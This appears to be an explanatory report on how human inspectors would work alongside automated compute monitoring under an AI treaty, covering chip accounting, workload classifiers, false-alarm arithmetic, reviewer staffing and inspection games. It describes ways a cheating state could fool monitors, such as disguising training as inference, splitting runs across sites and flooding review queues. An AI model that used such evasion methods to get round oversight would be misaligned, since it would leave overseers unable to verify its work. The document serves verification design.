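# Human inspector review alongside automated compute monitoring in an AI treaty

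## How automated compute monitoring works and where inspectors enter

Automated compute monitoring uses sensors and software to check what large stocks of AI chips are doing. An AI chip is a processor built for the arithmetic behind modern AI, such as Nvidia's H100 or Google's TPU. "Compute" refers both to this hardware and to the amount of calculation it performs. Several research groups have proposed such monitoring as a central part of a future treaty to limit AI training, reasoning that rival states will hold back only if each can check on the others. The monitoring would miss some violations and mark some innocent activity as suspicious, so the treaty would also authorise human inspectors to examine records, code, staff or sites.

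In late 2026 governments have no treaty inspectorate for AI, only talks between the United States and China and voluntary steps by companies. OpenAI, for example, has agreed in some form to let outside evaluators work inside the company, according to thezvi in *AI #197*. The talks are about sharing test methods and opening an alert channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in November to keep humans involved in major military decisions, by the US Treasury secretary's account, but TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* records no explanation from either government of how anyone would monitor compliance.

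### Why the proposals watch chips

Large numbers of AI chips are easier to track than data and algorithms, which copy easily and fit on a drive, because thousands of chips need a building, a power supply and a manufacturer. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists that does not state the UN's own position, gives five reasons for checking AI development through its hardware: frontier AI requires compute, large installations are detectable, governments can withhold chips from those who break the rules, compute can be measured, and few companies have enough of it to matter. Concentration is greatest in manufacturing, where TSMC makes roughly 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

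Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue for tracking chips rather than searching for data centres, even though data centres are bigger and harder to move. The world has tens of thousands of data centres, only a small fraction of which are likely to house AI chips, and developers are getting better at spreading one training run over several sites. Fewer than 20 plants fabricate cutting-edge chips, so counting what leaves those plants is easier than searching the world for disguised data centres.

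The rule is that no training run may use more than an agreed total of computation. A looser treaty might allow runs above this ceiling if the state declares them first. Both versions use the size of a run as a proxy for danger, because nobody yet knows how to write a rule about danger itself that a sensor could check. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that this proxy will become less reliable, because better algorithms will produce dangerous results from smaller runs and some of the danger will come from what developers do with a model after its main training. If the ceiling is badly chosen, even a perfect monitor would let dangerous runs through, and adding inspectors would not fix that.

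A ceiling on a whole run is also hard to check hour by hour because no single hour of chip activity breaches it. The proposed solution is compute accounting, in which the operator of a data centre keeps a registry of every workload (a job that runs on the chips, such as training a model). The inspectorate verifies as many entries as it can, and the two sides then add up the chip-hours. If too few unexplained hours remain for a forbidden run, the operator has shown that it kept to the ceiling. However, in Scher and Thiergart's example, an operator declares a run of 10^25 operations while its chips perform 1.5 × 10^25, because chips often repeat calculations to save memory. The repetition is legitimate, but it leaves a surplus half the size of the declared run, some of which a cheat could use for something else.

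All of this concerns declared compute, meaning chips whose location and use a state has reported under the treaty. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research institute RAND, say the inspectorate must both confirm that declared uses follow the rules and rule out undeclared uses, in known or hidden data centres. They add that a state intent on cheating will choose whichever part of the system is most likely to miss it. A monitor has sensors only where the treaty has put them, so it receives no records from a hidden data centre. Undeclared use there is one kind of coverage gap, meaning a class of violations that the monitor cannot observe or does not recognise.

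### The path of one record

Suppose an operator has declared that it uses a group of 128 chips for inference, which means answering users' requests with an existing model. A record is one logged unit of chip activity, and in this example each record covers one hour of the group's work. A workload that lasts for weeks will produce hundreds of records.

Sensors first log how much power a group of chips draws and how much data it exchanges with other groups in the building. These measurements help distinguish training from inference, because the two load the hardware differently. Chips that train one large model together must keep exchanging gradients, the corrections to the model's internal numbers computed from each batch of data, and this takes a lot of bandwidth. During inference, groups need to send each other little more than text. Power draw may differ too, since a chip works harder while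 processing a user's prompt than while generating the answer.

A workload classifier, the part of the monitor that infers the type of workload from such measurements, then scores how far the record departs from what the operator declared. Scher and Thiergart report that earlier attempts to classify workloads from outside signals have been effective, but that a government trying to fool the classifier poses a harder problem. They estimate that a cheating government could make training look like inference by running it perhaps 20% slower, a slowdown that a state with billions to spend would readily accept.

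Scher and Thiergart's remedy brings in an inspector before any alarm occurs. While the operator runs its usual permitted workloads, the inspector reads the code to confirm that they are what the operator says they are, and takes readings that become the baseline for that site. Afterwards, the software compares each new record with the baseline, and the inspector no longer needs the code. The automated monitoring therefore depends from the start on the inspector's work and judgement, and that judgement could be wrong. Scher and Thiergart concede that an inspector may find it difficult to be sure that the code on the screen is the code on the chips.

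If the score passes a set threshold, the monitor raises an alarm, marking the record as a possible violation. Our hour of inference might set one off just because the operator switched to a new model on Tuesday and the baseline still describes the old one.

The marked record goes to a reviewer, an inspector who works only on records. The reviewer can compare it with the registry, ask the operator for an explanation, or have someone read the code again. A more demanding check is to re-run part of the declared workload in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak secrets, and see whether the results match. That would settle many cases, but such data centres do not exist yet, and building one that rival powers both trust would be hard.

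After the review, the inspectorate finds that the record was permitted, finds that it was a violation, or reports that it cannot tell. Refusing to cooperate so that the matter stays undecided does not protect an operator. Baker and colleagues point out that in nuclear non-proliferation, inspectors may presume from a refusal that there is something to hide, and that an AI agreement could make the refusal itself a breach.

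If the treaty follows the nuclear model, the inspectorate's role ends once it reports an apparent breach. The International Atomic Energy Agency verifies compliance and refers apparent breaches to states, mostly by reporting them to the UN Security Council, and governments decide how to respond. A finding therefore has to persuade people who never saw the record, some of whom will be allies of the accused. A classifier's score alone is unlikely to persuade them, but a reviewer who can explain what the chips were doing has a better chance.

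### Two error rates and an example

Two numbers describe how well a monitor works. The detection rate is the share of real violations that it recognises. The false-alarm rate is the share of permitted records that it wrongly marks. If *s* is a record's score and *t* the threshold for an alarm, then

detection rate = P(*s* > *t* | violation)

false-alarm rate = P(*s* > *t* | permitted).

Lowering *t* raises both. With a given classifier and given sensors, the inspectorate can buy more detections only by accepting more false alarms.

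A hypothetical monitor scores 100,000 records a month, 20 of which are violations. If it detects 80% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of permitted records, it catches 16 violations, misses 4, and flags about 1,000 permitted records.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Permitted records | about 1,000 | about 98,980 | 99,980 |
| All records | about 1,016 | about 98,984 | 100,000 |

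More than 98% of alarms are false, even with a false-alarm rate of 1%. That rate is the share of permitted records that the system wrongly marks, and permitted records outnumber violations by about 5,000 to one. Someone who opens a marked record has about one chance in 64 of looking at a real violation.

The example simplifies the arithmetic by treating each violation as a single record, but a forbidden training run would last for weeks and leave many records. If the monitor missed each record independently 20% of the time, a run with just five records would escape detection only 0.2^5 of the time, or about three times in 10,000. The misses are probably not independent, because a disguise that gets one hour of training past the classifier will presumably get the next hour past it too. The chance of missing a long run entirely is therefore somewhere between that figure and 20%.

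### Three jobs for people

Inspectors can do three different things for such a system, and it matters which of them "human oversight" refers to in a given proposal.

In alarm review, reviewers examine the records that the monitor has marked. In the example, they sort 16 violations from about 1,000 false alarms. This makes the output usable, since no government will accuse another based on a list that is 98% false alarms. But however good the reviewers are, they cannot find the other 4 violations, because the monitor did not mark them.

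To find the violations the monitor missed, people have to check records that raised no alarm. A random audit does this by sampling those records. Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors visit declared data centres and check that a random sample of the expected chips is there. MIRI published their paper, and its plain-language *Summary* of it also includes re-running a fraction of the logged activity. In the table, only about one in 25,000 of the records that raised no alarm is a violation, so violations are hard to find by sampling. Baker and colleagues warn more generally that methods built on sampling and approximation may fail to tell a small violation from statistical noise.

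Inspectors can also examine the monitor itself. They can check the sensors for tampering, take fresh baselines when an operator changes its models, and run workloads of a known type to see which ones raise an alarm. The UN Scientific Advisory Board holds that rival states would need to audit the hardware and software jointly before either could trust that the other had not built in a back door. This job gets less attention than reviewing alarms, perhaps because it produces no violations to report, but inspectors need it to estimate the detection rate, which the example simply assumes is 80%. A real inspectorate would see 1,016 alarms and, after a month of good work, 16 confirmed violations, but it could not tell from those figures that there had been 20. To estimate how many it missed, it would have to test the monitor on known cases or audit workloads that raised no alarm.

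According to the Scientific Advisory Board's brief, verification hardware has the advantage of not depending on an auditor's capacity to keep up with a growing number of AI systems, and is especially attractive where the parties cannot agree on an auditor they all trust. This is a fair objection to human inspection in the long run, but it has less force for a treaty signed soon. Inspectors could start counting chips almost at once with present technology, and reading code also needs little new research, if the inspected state permits it. Baker and colleagues expect that determined states could get around the technical methods until research has made substantial progress. An early treaty would probably have to start with many inspectors and weak automated monitoring.

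### What to do about a faulty monitor

Suppose a test shows that the hypothetical monitor misses a fifth of all violations. The governments behind it can afford some responses but not all. They could hire more reviewers and leave the software unchanged. They could retrain the monitor on new labelled examples, including the missed violations, while keeping its sensors and design. Or they could replace it with a different method of verification, such as tamper-proof devices that sit beside each chip and inspect its work directly.

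These responses affect different numbers in the table. Assigning more inspectors to alarm review would clear the 1,016 alarms faster but would not find the 4 missed violations. Only inspectors assigned to random audits could find one. Retraining the monitor might raise the 80% detection rate, but only if the sensors pick up some difference between the missed violations and permitted work. Replacement hardware can supply the missing measurement, but the Scientific Advisory Board found experts divided over whether hardware fit for use between states is feasible. The optimists suggested that reaching production at scale would take two years and tens of millions of dollars. The hypothetical monitor would miss another 96 violations in those two years, so governments that chose replacement would still have to decide how many inspectors to pay in the meantime and which records to give them.

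## Which coverage gaps a human reviewer can close

Which records inspectors should get depends on why the monitor misses violations, which can happen for five reasons. A state may never have declared the chips. The classifier may mislabel a declared workload. A developer may split a forbidden run into parts that each look permitted. The label may be right, but the treaty may not make clear whether that kind of work is allowed. Or the work may happen where inspectors have no right to look, such as a military site or a system full of private customer data. Reviewing records helps a lot with wrong labels, somewhat with split runs, unclear rules and closed sites, and not at all with undeclared chips.

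### Chips that nobody declared

Suppose a state has acquired a million AI chips and keeps 5,000 of them in a secret building. The building has no treaty sensors, so reading all 100,000 of the hypothetical monitor's monthly records would not improve a reviewer's chance of finding those chips.

Counting works better. Scher and Thiergart would fix the location of every chip once, through self-reports and inspections or by watching the factories, and then keep the chips under observation, for instance with security cameras. The inspectorate can then do a subtraction:

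missing chips = chips acquired − chips counted at declared sites − chips scrapped with proof

Suppose a state should have 1,000,000 chips. If inspectors count 985,000 and accept proof that the state scrapped another 10,000, then 5,000 are missing. Bad bookkeeping could easily produce an error of that size, which is half a percent of the total. But 5,000 chips are enough to matter, since Scher and Thiergart give that number as an example of the size of a site that could join similar sites in a large training run. The count therefore has to be accurate to well under one percent, which will probably be hardest for chips sold before anyone kept track of them.

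The subtraction doesn't show where the building is, so states would have to find it using sources unrelated to the monitor. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists five that don't need the suspected state's permission: satellite and thermal images, whistleblowers, energy data, customs records and financial intelligence. It also describes a weakness of each and concludes that no single method is foolproof.

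Whistleblowers receive the most hopeful assessments in this literature. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, notes that a data centre needs researchers, operators, air-conditioning technicians and hardware vendors, any of whom might talk. It predicts that whistleblowers will come forward because states would sign such a treaty only amid widespread alarm about AI. This seems optimistic, because a government with a secret project can choose staff who do not share the alarm. Baker and colleagues are more cautious, saying that whether the method works depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are.

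Wasil and colleagues cite a precedent in finance, where the US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants a share of the penalties. In 2016 three informants exposed Merrill Lynch's misuse of customer funds, which led to a $415 million settlement and $83 million in awards. But American law protected those informants, while someone who reports a hidden data centre to a treaty body is exposing their own government. Wasil and colleagues suggest regular in-person interviews, so that an employee who wants to talk does not first have to find a safe way to reach the inspectorate.

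Once inspectors have an address, they can quickly check whether the site holds undeclared chips, if the state lets them in. Undeclared chips breach the treaty whatever they are running, so the inspectors don't have to classify the workload.

### Declared work with the wrong label

The 128 chips that an operator declared as inference could be helping to train a forbidden model. In that case, the sensors would work and the record would arrive, but the classifier would label the record as inference and the monitor would raise no alarm.

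How often this would happen depends heavily on whether the operator is trying to hide. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe to the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded seventeen language models and twenty-five non-AI workloads. They then disguised training in four ways and tested whether a classifier trained on three of the disguises would recognise the fourth. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, ran a larger test of this kind, with twenty families of disguise on nine models of chip, using the readings that chips report about themselves. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated metering at the building's power supply.

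| Study | What it measured | Main result | Hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current to one chip | 97% accuracy | 48–88% detected; at least 98% with an added rule |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Chips' own readings | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% accuracy |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated power of a whole facility | At least 96% of undisguised runs detected | 27% of five-minute windows; 87% of runs after a day |

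The last column is the relevant one for a treaty, and its results are less discouraging than they look. A real run lasts for weeks, which gives the inspectorate many chances to detect it, and the strongest disguise in the simulation needed 93% more computation to train an equally good model. However, the results cover only disguises that a handful of researchers thought of. Gargiulo and Kulp added their extra rule after seeing which disguise beat the classifier, and an inspectorate would not have that advantage against a method it had never seen. Rahman and Tajdari's results also assume that the operator cannot falsify the chips' readings, and preventing that would require tamper-resistant hardware.

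Power draw is a poor guide for a more basic reason. In simplified form,

*P* = *rF* + *P*₀

where *P* is the power, *F* the number of operations per second, *r* the energy each operation costs and *P*₀ the overhead, such as cooling. The meter gives only *P*, and the operator influences everything on the right-hand side. Many cheap operations draw the same power as a few expensive ones, so a single reading fits many different workloads.

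*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much hidden computation a power meter might fail to rule out, as a fraction of the machine's declared capacity. Using measurements from Nvidia A100 chips, it finds a worst case of 1.16. The fraction can exceed 1 because chips perform some kinds of arithmetic faster than the kind the operator declared. The 1.16 figure is a deliberately pessimistic bound, but even a concrete schedule designed to fool the meter hid at least 0.41 of declared capacity.

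Network traffic is also becoming less informative. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes newer training methods in which chips exchange gradients much less often, and says operators could probably mask the traffic pattern.

Comparing records with a baseline of declared work avoids the need to recognise training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this method on one chip with one small model. The detector learned only from recordings of permitted work. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden inside inference and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. These figures probably overstate how well the method would work in practice, because the disguises did not adapt to the detector and a real operator would have far more kinds of work to declare.

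An inspector has to witness the recording of permitted work that serves as the monitor's baseline, because if training contaminates it, the monitor can later miss hidden training without any sign of trouble. Afterwards, the inspector should run known training to check that the alarm goes off. Kimpson found that this test must resemble well-hidden training, because one of his faulty monitors still detected ordinary training but missed the hidden kind.

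To tell whether the 128 chips are serving customers or training a model, an inspector can read the code and work logs and talk to the engineers. Serving customers leaves request logs and complaints about slow answers, while training leaves saved copies of a half-finished model and notes about why a run crashed. These traces would expose a careless operator, but a careful one could fake or delete them and coach the engineers.

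Re-running the declared work gives stronger evidence. When Kimpson and colleagues let the verifier do this and also observe the chips' operating conditions, the bound on the hidden fraction fell about twentyfold in the most restrictive case, from 1.16 to 0.059. At a site with 100,000 chips, that bound would still allow the work of nearly 6,000 to be hidden.

Inspectors could also make the label matter less. Scher and Thiergart propose limiting how much data can pass in and out of each group of chips to a rate that is enough for text but too little for gradients. An inspector would check the connections without needing to see any code. A group of 128 chips could still train a model on its own, but at 4 × 10^14 operations per second per chip, a plausible rate for an H100, it would need about six years to reach 10^25 operations.

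Wrong labels on permitted work are easier for a reviewer to correct. Kimpson tested two of Gargiulo and Kulp's published classifiers on his own recordings. The one hardened against disguises labeled every window of prompt-reading, a normal part of inference, as training. The other mislabeled only 2.4% of those windows but missed one hidden run completely. An inspectorate that chooses the hardened classifier will get many false alarms, but a reviewer who can read the code should be able to dismiss most of them.

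### Runs split across sites or accounts

Even when every label is correct, the compute total can be wrong if a developer divides a training run among several sites or customer accounts, because each part may stay below the ceiling while the whole exceeds it. Researchers call this compute structuring, after the practice of splitting bank transactions to avoid reporting rules.

Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, asked whether cloud companies could detect a run that had been split or masked. They listed the ways to do this, wrote a detection procedure and argued case by case that it would work, but they ran no experiment.

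The procedure is deliberately crude. It compares each job's total operations, speed and bandwidth between machines with a separate threshold for each. A job above all three thresholds counts as training, and a job above only one or two counts as potential training. Seferis and Fist suggest setting the operations threshold at 10^24, so that the procedure still detects the parts of a large run. That is a hundredth of the level at which a 2023 US order, since rescinded, required reports. The procedure then adds up a customer's jobs if they follow one another, or run at the same time and exchange data. If the sum is too large, the customer goes on a list for inspection.

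The argument's strongest point is that a customer can add fake activity to a job but cannot remove the computation that training needs. Rahman and Tajdari hold that the defence against structuring fails if cloud companies cannot recognise disguised training. Seferis and Fist would presumably reply that a cloud company need only recognise a large job. That puts more innocent customers on the inspectors' list, which Seferis and Fist accept because so few companies can afford to train the most advanced models.

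They conclude that detection is likely feasible if there are only a few capable cloud companies, and if these check their customers' identities and share reports with one another or a central body. The one failure they identify is training whose parts barely communicate. They considered this unproven at scale, citing experiments on models of up to a billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers). *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites start-ups that have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents. Those models are still small, but they suggest that this assessment needs regular checking.

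Seferis and Fist consider a cheating customer who uses an honest cloud company. A treaty faces a bigger problem, because a state that runs its own data centres could be both the customer and the cloud company. It would then write the reports meant to reveal its own cheating.

A reviewer who has the records of only one site cannot detect a project split across several, because nothing at that site looks wrong. Reviewers would need the records of all the sites together. They could then check who pays for each job, whether engineers at different sites belong to one team, and whether a model saved at one site became the starting point at another. A match between saved models would be close to proof, but only if the operator hands over the real models.

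### Work whose status the treaty leaves open

Suppose a laboratory trains a model, for safety reasons, to admit when it does not know something. The model also becomes better at mathematics because it stops building on its own bad guesses. The classifier correctly labels the work as training, but that label does not determine whether the treaty allows it.

If a treaty only caps computing operations, the rule is easy to apply because the laboratory declares each run and the inspectorate counts it, whatever the motive. The task is harder if the treaty exempts safety research or forbids work that makes models more capable, because motive can then matter. An inspector can collect evidence that no sensor provides, such as the plan written before the experiment, the work logs, test scores from before and after, and records of what the laboratory did with the improved model. In an interview, staff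 might reveal that everyone expected the model to improve at mathematics and that the experiment was funded for that reason.

An inspector's review would establish what happened and perhaps why, but only the governments that signed the treaty can decide whether the exemption covers an experiment with both effects. If inspectors decide it themselves, two inspectors in rival countries may reach opposite answers, and a classifier later trained on their labels would learn the inconsistency. It would be better for inspectors to report the facts, refer the question to the treaty's governing body and apply its answer to later cases.

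Existing rules leave a much larger gap. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared regulations that use computing thresholds and found that all of them attach duties to training and none to inference. If a treaty copied them, a developer could use enormous amounts of computation to run a finished model, and a human reviewer who confirmed the monitoring data would still have no grounds to call it a violation.

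### Sites and data that inspectors may not see

Some sites may be closed to inspectors, such as a military data centre with 10,000 declared chips. Supply records can confirm the number of chips, and a meter on the incoming power line can show that they are busy, but power use alone reveals little about how much computation they do. At the same rate as before, 10,000 chips would reach 10^25 operations in about a month, so the cautious course is to treat all of their working hours as unexplained. A closed site with 500 chips would need about 19 months, so a treaty might tolerate a few such sites, as long as they could not combine their computation.

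What a state reveals to prove its compliance may make it less secure. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, calls this underlying problem the transparency-security tradeoff. The usual compromise in arms control is managed access, in which the host and the inspectors negotiate what the inspectors will see. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a host can cover sensitive equipment and log off computers during a challenge inspection, but must then make a reasonable effort to address the inspectors' concern another way.

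At the military data centre, the two sides might first agree on a narrow question, such as whether any job last year used more than 10^24 operations. The host would then produce the job log with project names blacked out and chip-hours left in. The inspectors would choose which entries to examine. They could read the code for those entries on the host's computer, in the host's building, but could not take copies. They would leave with an answer of "yes", "no" or "cannot tell".

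Such a visit could show that the jobs were small, but not what the models were for, what data went into them or whether they were dangerous. The host would also have supplied the log, so unless the inspectors can compare it with an independent measurement or re-run some of the work, a "no" from them mostly means that the host's paperwork is consistent.

Harack and colleagues propose eventually replacing much of this human review with machines. Their scheme needs purpose-built verification hardware in data centres and a data centre that both sides trust with secret material. They judge that rules on data-centre computation cannot be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. They expect verification of AI-enabled weapons to remain limited even then.

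Private customer data is an easier case, because an inspector can find out whether chips are training a model without reading customers' messages. Rahman and Tajdari's monitor used readings such as power, temperature and memory use, and had no access to code, data or the model. An inspector can usually work with job logs that leave out customers' names and messages. These logs don't show what customers are doing with the model, but that matters only if the treaty restricts its use.

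Sensors can leak secrets as well. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier research that used physical signals to recover the design and internal numbers of AI models, and even users' text. Their own probe took about 10 million readings a second next to the chip, while the simulated facility meter of Kimpson and colleagues needed only two a second. A military host would probably accept the slow meter much more readily, and want its own engineers to take the fast one apart before allowing it on site.

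## Reviewing alarms: workload, backlogs and lost detections

Reviewers who see only alarms never see the 4 violations that the hypothetical monitor misses each month, and they will wrongly dismiss some of the 16 it catches. If they recognise 70% of the real violations they review, they will confirm about 11 of the 16 and dismiss about 5. The 70% is an assumed figure that allows for weak evidence, tiredness and convincing cover stories.

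share confirmed = monitor's detection rate × reviewers' detection rate = 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56

Adding reviewers has lowered the share of violations found from 80% to 56%, and even perfect reviewers would only bring it back to 80%. The gap may also widen unnoticed. *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* (2024) describes how an authority that stops checking anyone an algorithm rates as safe will not notice when conditions later get worse.

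In return, the inspectorate makes far fewer false accusations. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from MIRI, Cankaya expects an agreement to collapse quickly if the verifying side treats every technical bug as a deliberate breach. He cites the mistaken intelligence on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical signs.

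Review delivers this benefit only if reviewers very rarely uphold false alarms. If they upheld 1% of the roughly 1,000 false alarms each month, they would report 10 false violations alongside 11 real ones, and an accused state could fairly say that the inspectorate was wrong about half the time. At 0.1%, they would report one false violation a month. Missing some real violations in exchange for fewer false accusations is probably still a good trade for a treaty, because a long training run may give reviewers further chances to catch a violation they dismissed, whereas a false accusation against a major power is hard to take back.

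### How many reviewers the alarms require

If an alarm takes 6 hours to examine and each reviewer has 120 working hours a month for this, the 1,016 alarms would take 6,096 hours, or about 51 reviewers. The 6-hour and 120-hour figures are guesses, since no inspectorate has done this work yet. Only 1.6% of the alarms are real, so reviewers would spend nearly all of that time examining permitted work.

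If the false-alarm rate were 0.2% instead of 1%, there would be about 216 alarms, which 11 reviewers could handle. This would require better sensors or a better classifier, because raising the threshold would also lower the 80% detection rate.

The example also covers only about 17,500 chips, if each of the 100,000 monthly records represents one hour of work by 128 chips, as in the inference example. A state with a million declared chips would need nearly 3,000 reviewers at the same rates. Cankaya wants to eliminate manual inspection wherever possible, partly for this reason. He expects a working system to screen millions of workloads a day, even if it samples sparsely.

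Reviewers could save a lot of time by grouping alarms. When an operator switches to a new model, hundreds of hourly records may set off the monitor for the same reason, and one explanation covers them all. If ten alarms shared a cause on average, 1,016 alarms would become about 100 cases, and ten people could handle them even if each case took 12 hours. But Tong, Laszka and colleagues (2019) caution in *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack*, a study of security alerts, that grouping alerts too aggressively can lose real attacks. A violator could start a forbidden run on the day of a model change and hope that a reviewer dismisses the whole batch.

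### Why buying more detection can backfire

So far the number of violations has stayed fixed at 20, but violators respond to monitoring. Economists study this with inspection games, mathematical models in which an inspector with limited resources faces someone deciding whether to break a rule. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) applies such a game to a regulator that uses AI to monitor a firm.

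The regulator moves first by committing to a detection technology. The firm then decides whether to engage in harmful conduct. If the regulator detects and punishes the conduct, the firm can stop, or it can pay to redesign the violation so that the regulator has to detect it again. In a compute treaty, the redesign would be a new way of disguising training.

The model caps penalties, and the game can settle into three patterns. Under full compliance, the firm never breaks the rule. Under "harm until recognition", it breaks the rule until it is caught. Under "persistent redesign", it pays for a new version every time. Each pattern is a Markov perfect equilibrium, meaning that neither side could do better by changing its strategy alone and that both base their choices only on the current situation.

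Jin and colleagues find that AI monitoring can move a firm from a strategy of persistent redesign to one of harm until recognition, but only if the regulator invests above a threshold. Below it, extra monitoring may give the regulator more cases without reducing total harm.

Faster recognition can give inspectors more cases without reducing violations, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a forbidden programme is worth 10 units a month to a violator, and each new disguise costs 30, including the eventual penalty. If inspectors take six months to recognise a disguise, each one earns the violator 60, so the programme continues and inspectors get two cases a year. If better software cuts the time to four months, each disguise still earns 40, so the programme still runs all year, but inspectors get three cases. A new disguise is no longer worthwhile only when inspectors recognise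 it in less than three months.

If the violator also gets AI tools that halve the cost of a disguise to 15, the inspectors have to recognise the disguise within six weeks. Jin and colleagues likewise find that the regulator's threshold rises when the firm can use AI to redesign more cheaply.

The law article *Adaptive Antitrust Agency Enforcement and the Use of AI* makes a parallel argument. It separates detection from recognition and holds that enforcement depends on how quickly an agency learns new patterns of conduct. Human reviewers could help with that learning even if they clear ordinary alarms slowly. A reviewer who spends a month on one strange alarm and discovers a new way of hiding violations may deter more cheating than one who closes 20 routine cases.

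However, the model is about firms, and a state might value a forbidden AI model more than it fears any penalty other states would impose. Faster recognition would not stop such a state from redesigning, but it would still show the other parties that the treaty was failing.

### What false alarms cost when reviewers are scarce

Jin and colleagues also consider what happens when people must review what the AI marks and there are too few of them. The false-alarm rate then matters as much as the intensity of detection. In the running example it matters more. Suppose the inspectorate can afford only 20 reviewers, who can examine 400 alarms a month and choose them at random. The share of violations confirmed is now

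monitor's detection rate × share of alarms examined × reviewers' detection rate

and the table applies this to four versions of the monitor.

| Monitor's detection rate | False-alarm rate | Alarms a month | Share examined | Violations confirmed, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 1,016 | 39% | 4.4 |
| 95% | 1% | 1,019 | 39% | 5.2 |
| 95% | 2% | 2,019 | 20% | 2.6 |
| 80% | 0.2% | 216 | 100% | 11.2 |

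Raising the detection rate to 95% adds less than one confirmed violation a month. If the inspectorate does this by lowering the alarm threshold, and that doubles false alarms, reviewers confirm fewer violations than they did at the old threshold. Cutting false alarms to 0.2% multiplies confirmed violations by two and a half and frees nine of the 20 reviewers for other work.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses a similar formula for company audits. An auditor who inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls, and recognises 80% of the faults in those, has a 32% chance of catching a given fault in one audit and about a 69% chance over three. The paper concludes that audits need better recognition and targeting rather than more auditors. The formula alone doesn't establish this, because doubling the share of controls inspected raises the chance of catching a fault in one audit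 exactly as much as doubling the recognition rate. The conclusion depends on software being cheaper than staff, which is plausible for routine checks but less so for interviews and code reading.

### Backlogs and the choice of which alarms to examine

A small but lasting shortage of reviewers creates a large backlog. With 45 reviewers instead of 51, the inspectorate can examine 900 alarms a month, so the queue grows by 116 a month and reaches nearly 1,400 after a year. A new alarm then waits more than six weeks for review. A forbidden run of 10^25 operations, which takes 10,000 chips about a month, could finish before anyone examined the first alarm it triggered.

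Even 51 reviewers would be too few in practice, because alarms don't arrive evenly. In a standard queueing model with random arrivals, an average of about 250 alarms would be waiting with 51 reviewers, compared with about one with 60. Real alarms would cluster more than the model assumes, so an inspectorate should plan for more than 60.

Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, study a general version of this problem, in which software decides the easy cases and passes doubtful ones to a fixed team of experts. The software sometimes drifts, meaning that it starts making more errors on the same kinds of cases. The team is then most needed and also most likely to be swamped, and retraining can take from hours to weeks. They prove that the best policy sends fewer cases to the experts as the queue grows, and more when the software drifts. Beyond a certain combination of case arrivals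 and drift, no policy can maintain safety standards without the queue growing endlessly.

Sending fewer cases to a busy team is risky under a treaty, though it makes sense for a bank or a hospital. A violator who knows the policy could create a queue on purpose by running permitted but unusual workloads, then start the forbidden run while the inspectorate is examining only the most suspicious alarms. An operator that set off 200 extra alarms a month would use up 1,200 hours of review, the work of ten people, at little cost to itself.

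The violator could also wait until the inspectors are busy. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) builds on a classic game by Dresher in which an inspector must spread a limited number of inspections over a larger number of periods, and the violator can count the inspections. If there is one inspection for two periods, and the violator loses as much by being caught as they gain by succeeding, the inspector should inspect in the first period only a third of the time, because using the inspection then leaves the violator free to cheat in the second. A treaty inspectorate would therefore do well to keep its queue length secret and hold some reviewers in reserve.

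When there isn't time to review every alarm, the inspectorate needs a triage rule for which to examine first. Tong and colleagues argue that any fixed order, including the obvious one of highest score first, helps a determined attacker, who can choose attacks of a kind that defenders rarely investigate. If 20 reviewers always took the 400 highest-scoring alarms, a violator whose disguise kept the score just above the alarm threshold would set off alarms every week and never face a review.

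They choose which alerts to investigate partly at random. They model a defender with a limited budget against an attacker who knows the defender's policy, the uninvestigated alerts and all past investigations, but not which alerts the defender will pick next. They compute a randomised policy that holds up against this attacker. In tests on network intrusion and fraud data, the policy was significantly more effective than the alternatives. *Get Your Workload in Order* (2018) had earlier treated database auditing as a similar game, in which would-be violators adjust to the audit policy.

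A treaty inspectorate could use a simpler mixture. Suppose it gives 200 of its 400 monthly reviews to the highest-scoring alarms and draws the other 200 at random from the remaining 816. A low-scoring alarm then has about a 25% chance of review. If a forbidden run sets off eight such alarms, there is an 89% chance that a reviewer examines at least one. Drawing all 400 at random would raise this to 98%, but reviewers would then skip most of the highest-scoring alarms, which is hard to defend if a skipped alarm turns out to be real.

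Nuclear inspectors already work selectively in one respect. The Additional Protocol widened the access of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), but the agency must not verify states' extra declarations "mechanistically or systematically", as quoted in PNNL's *A Retrospective of INFCIRCs 153 and 540*. The agency has access to certain locations "on a selective basis" to make sure that there is no undeclared nuclear material.

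### From a query to a site visit

A reviewer may be unable to explain an alarm on the 128 chips declared for inference. The treaty has to specify what happens next before anyone knows whose chips will be involved. A sensible procedure would start with the least intrusive step and set a deadline for each step, because a forbidden run can continue while the two sides exchange letters.

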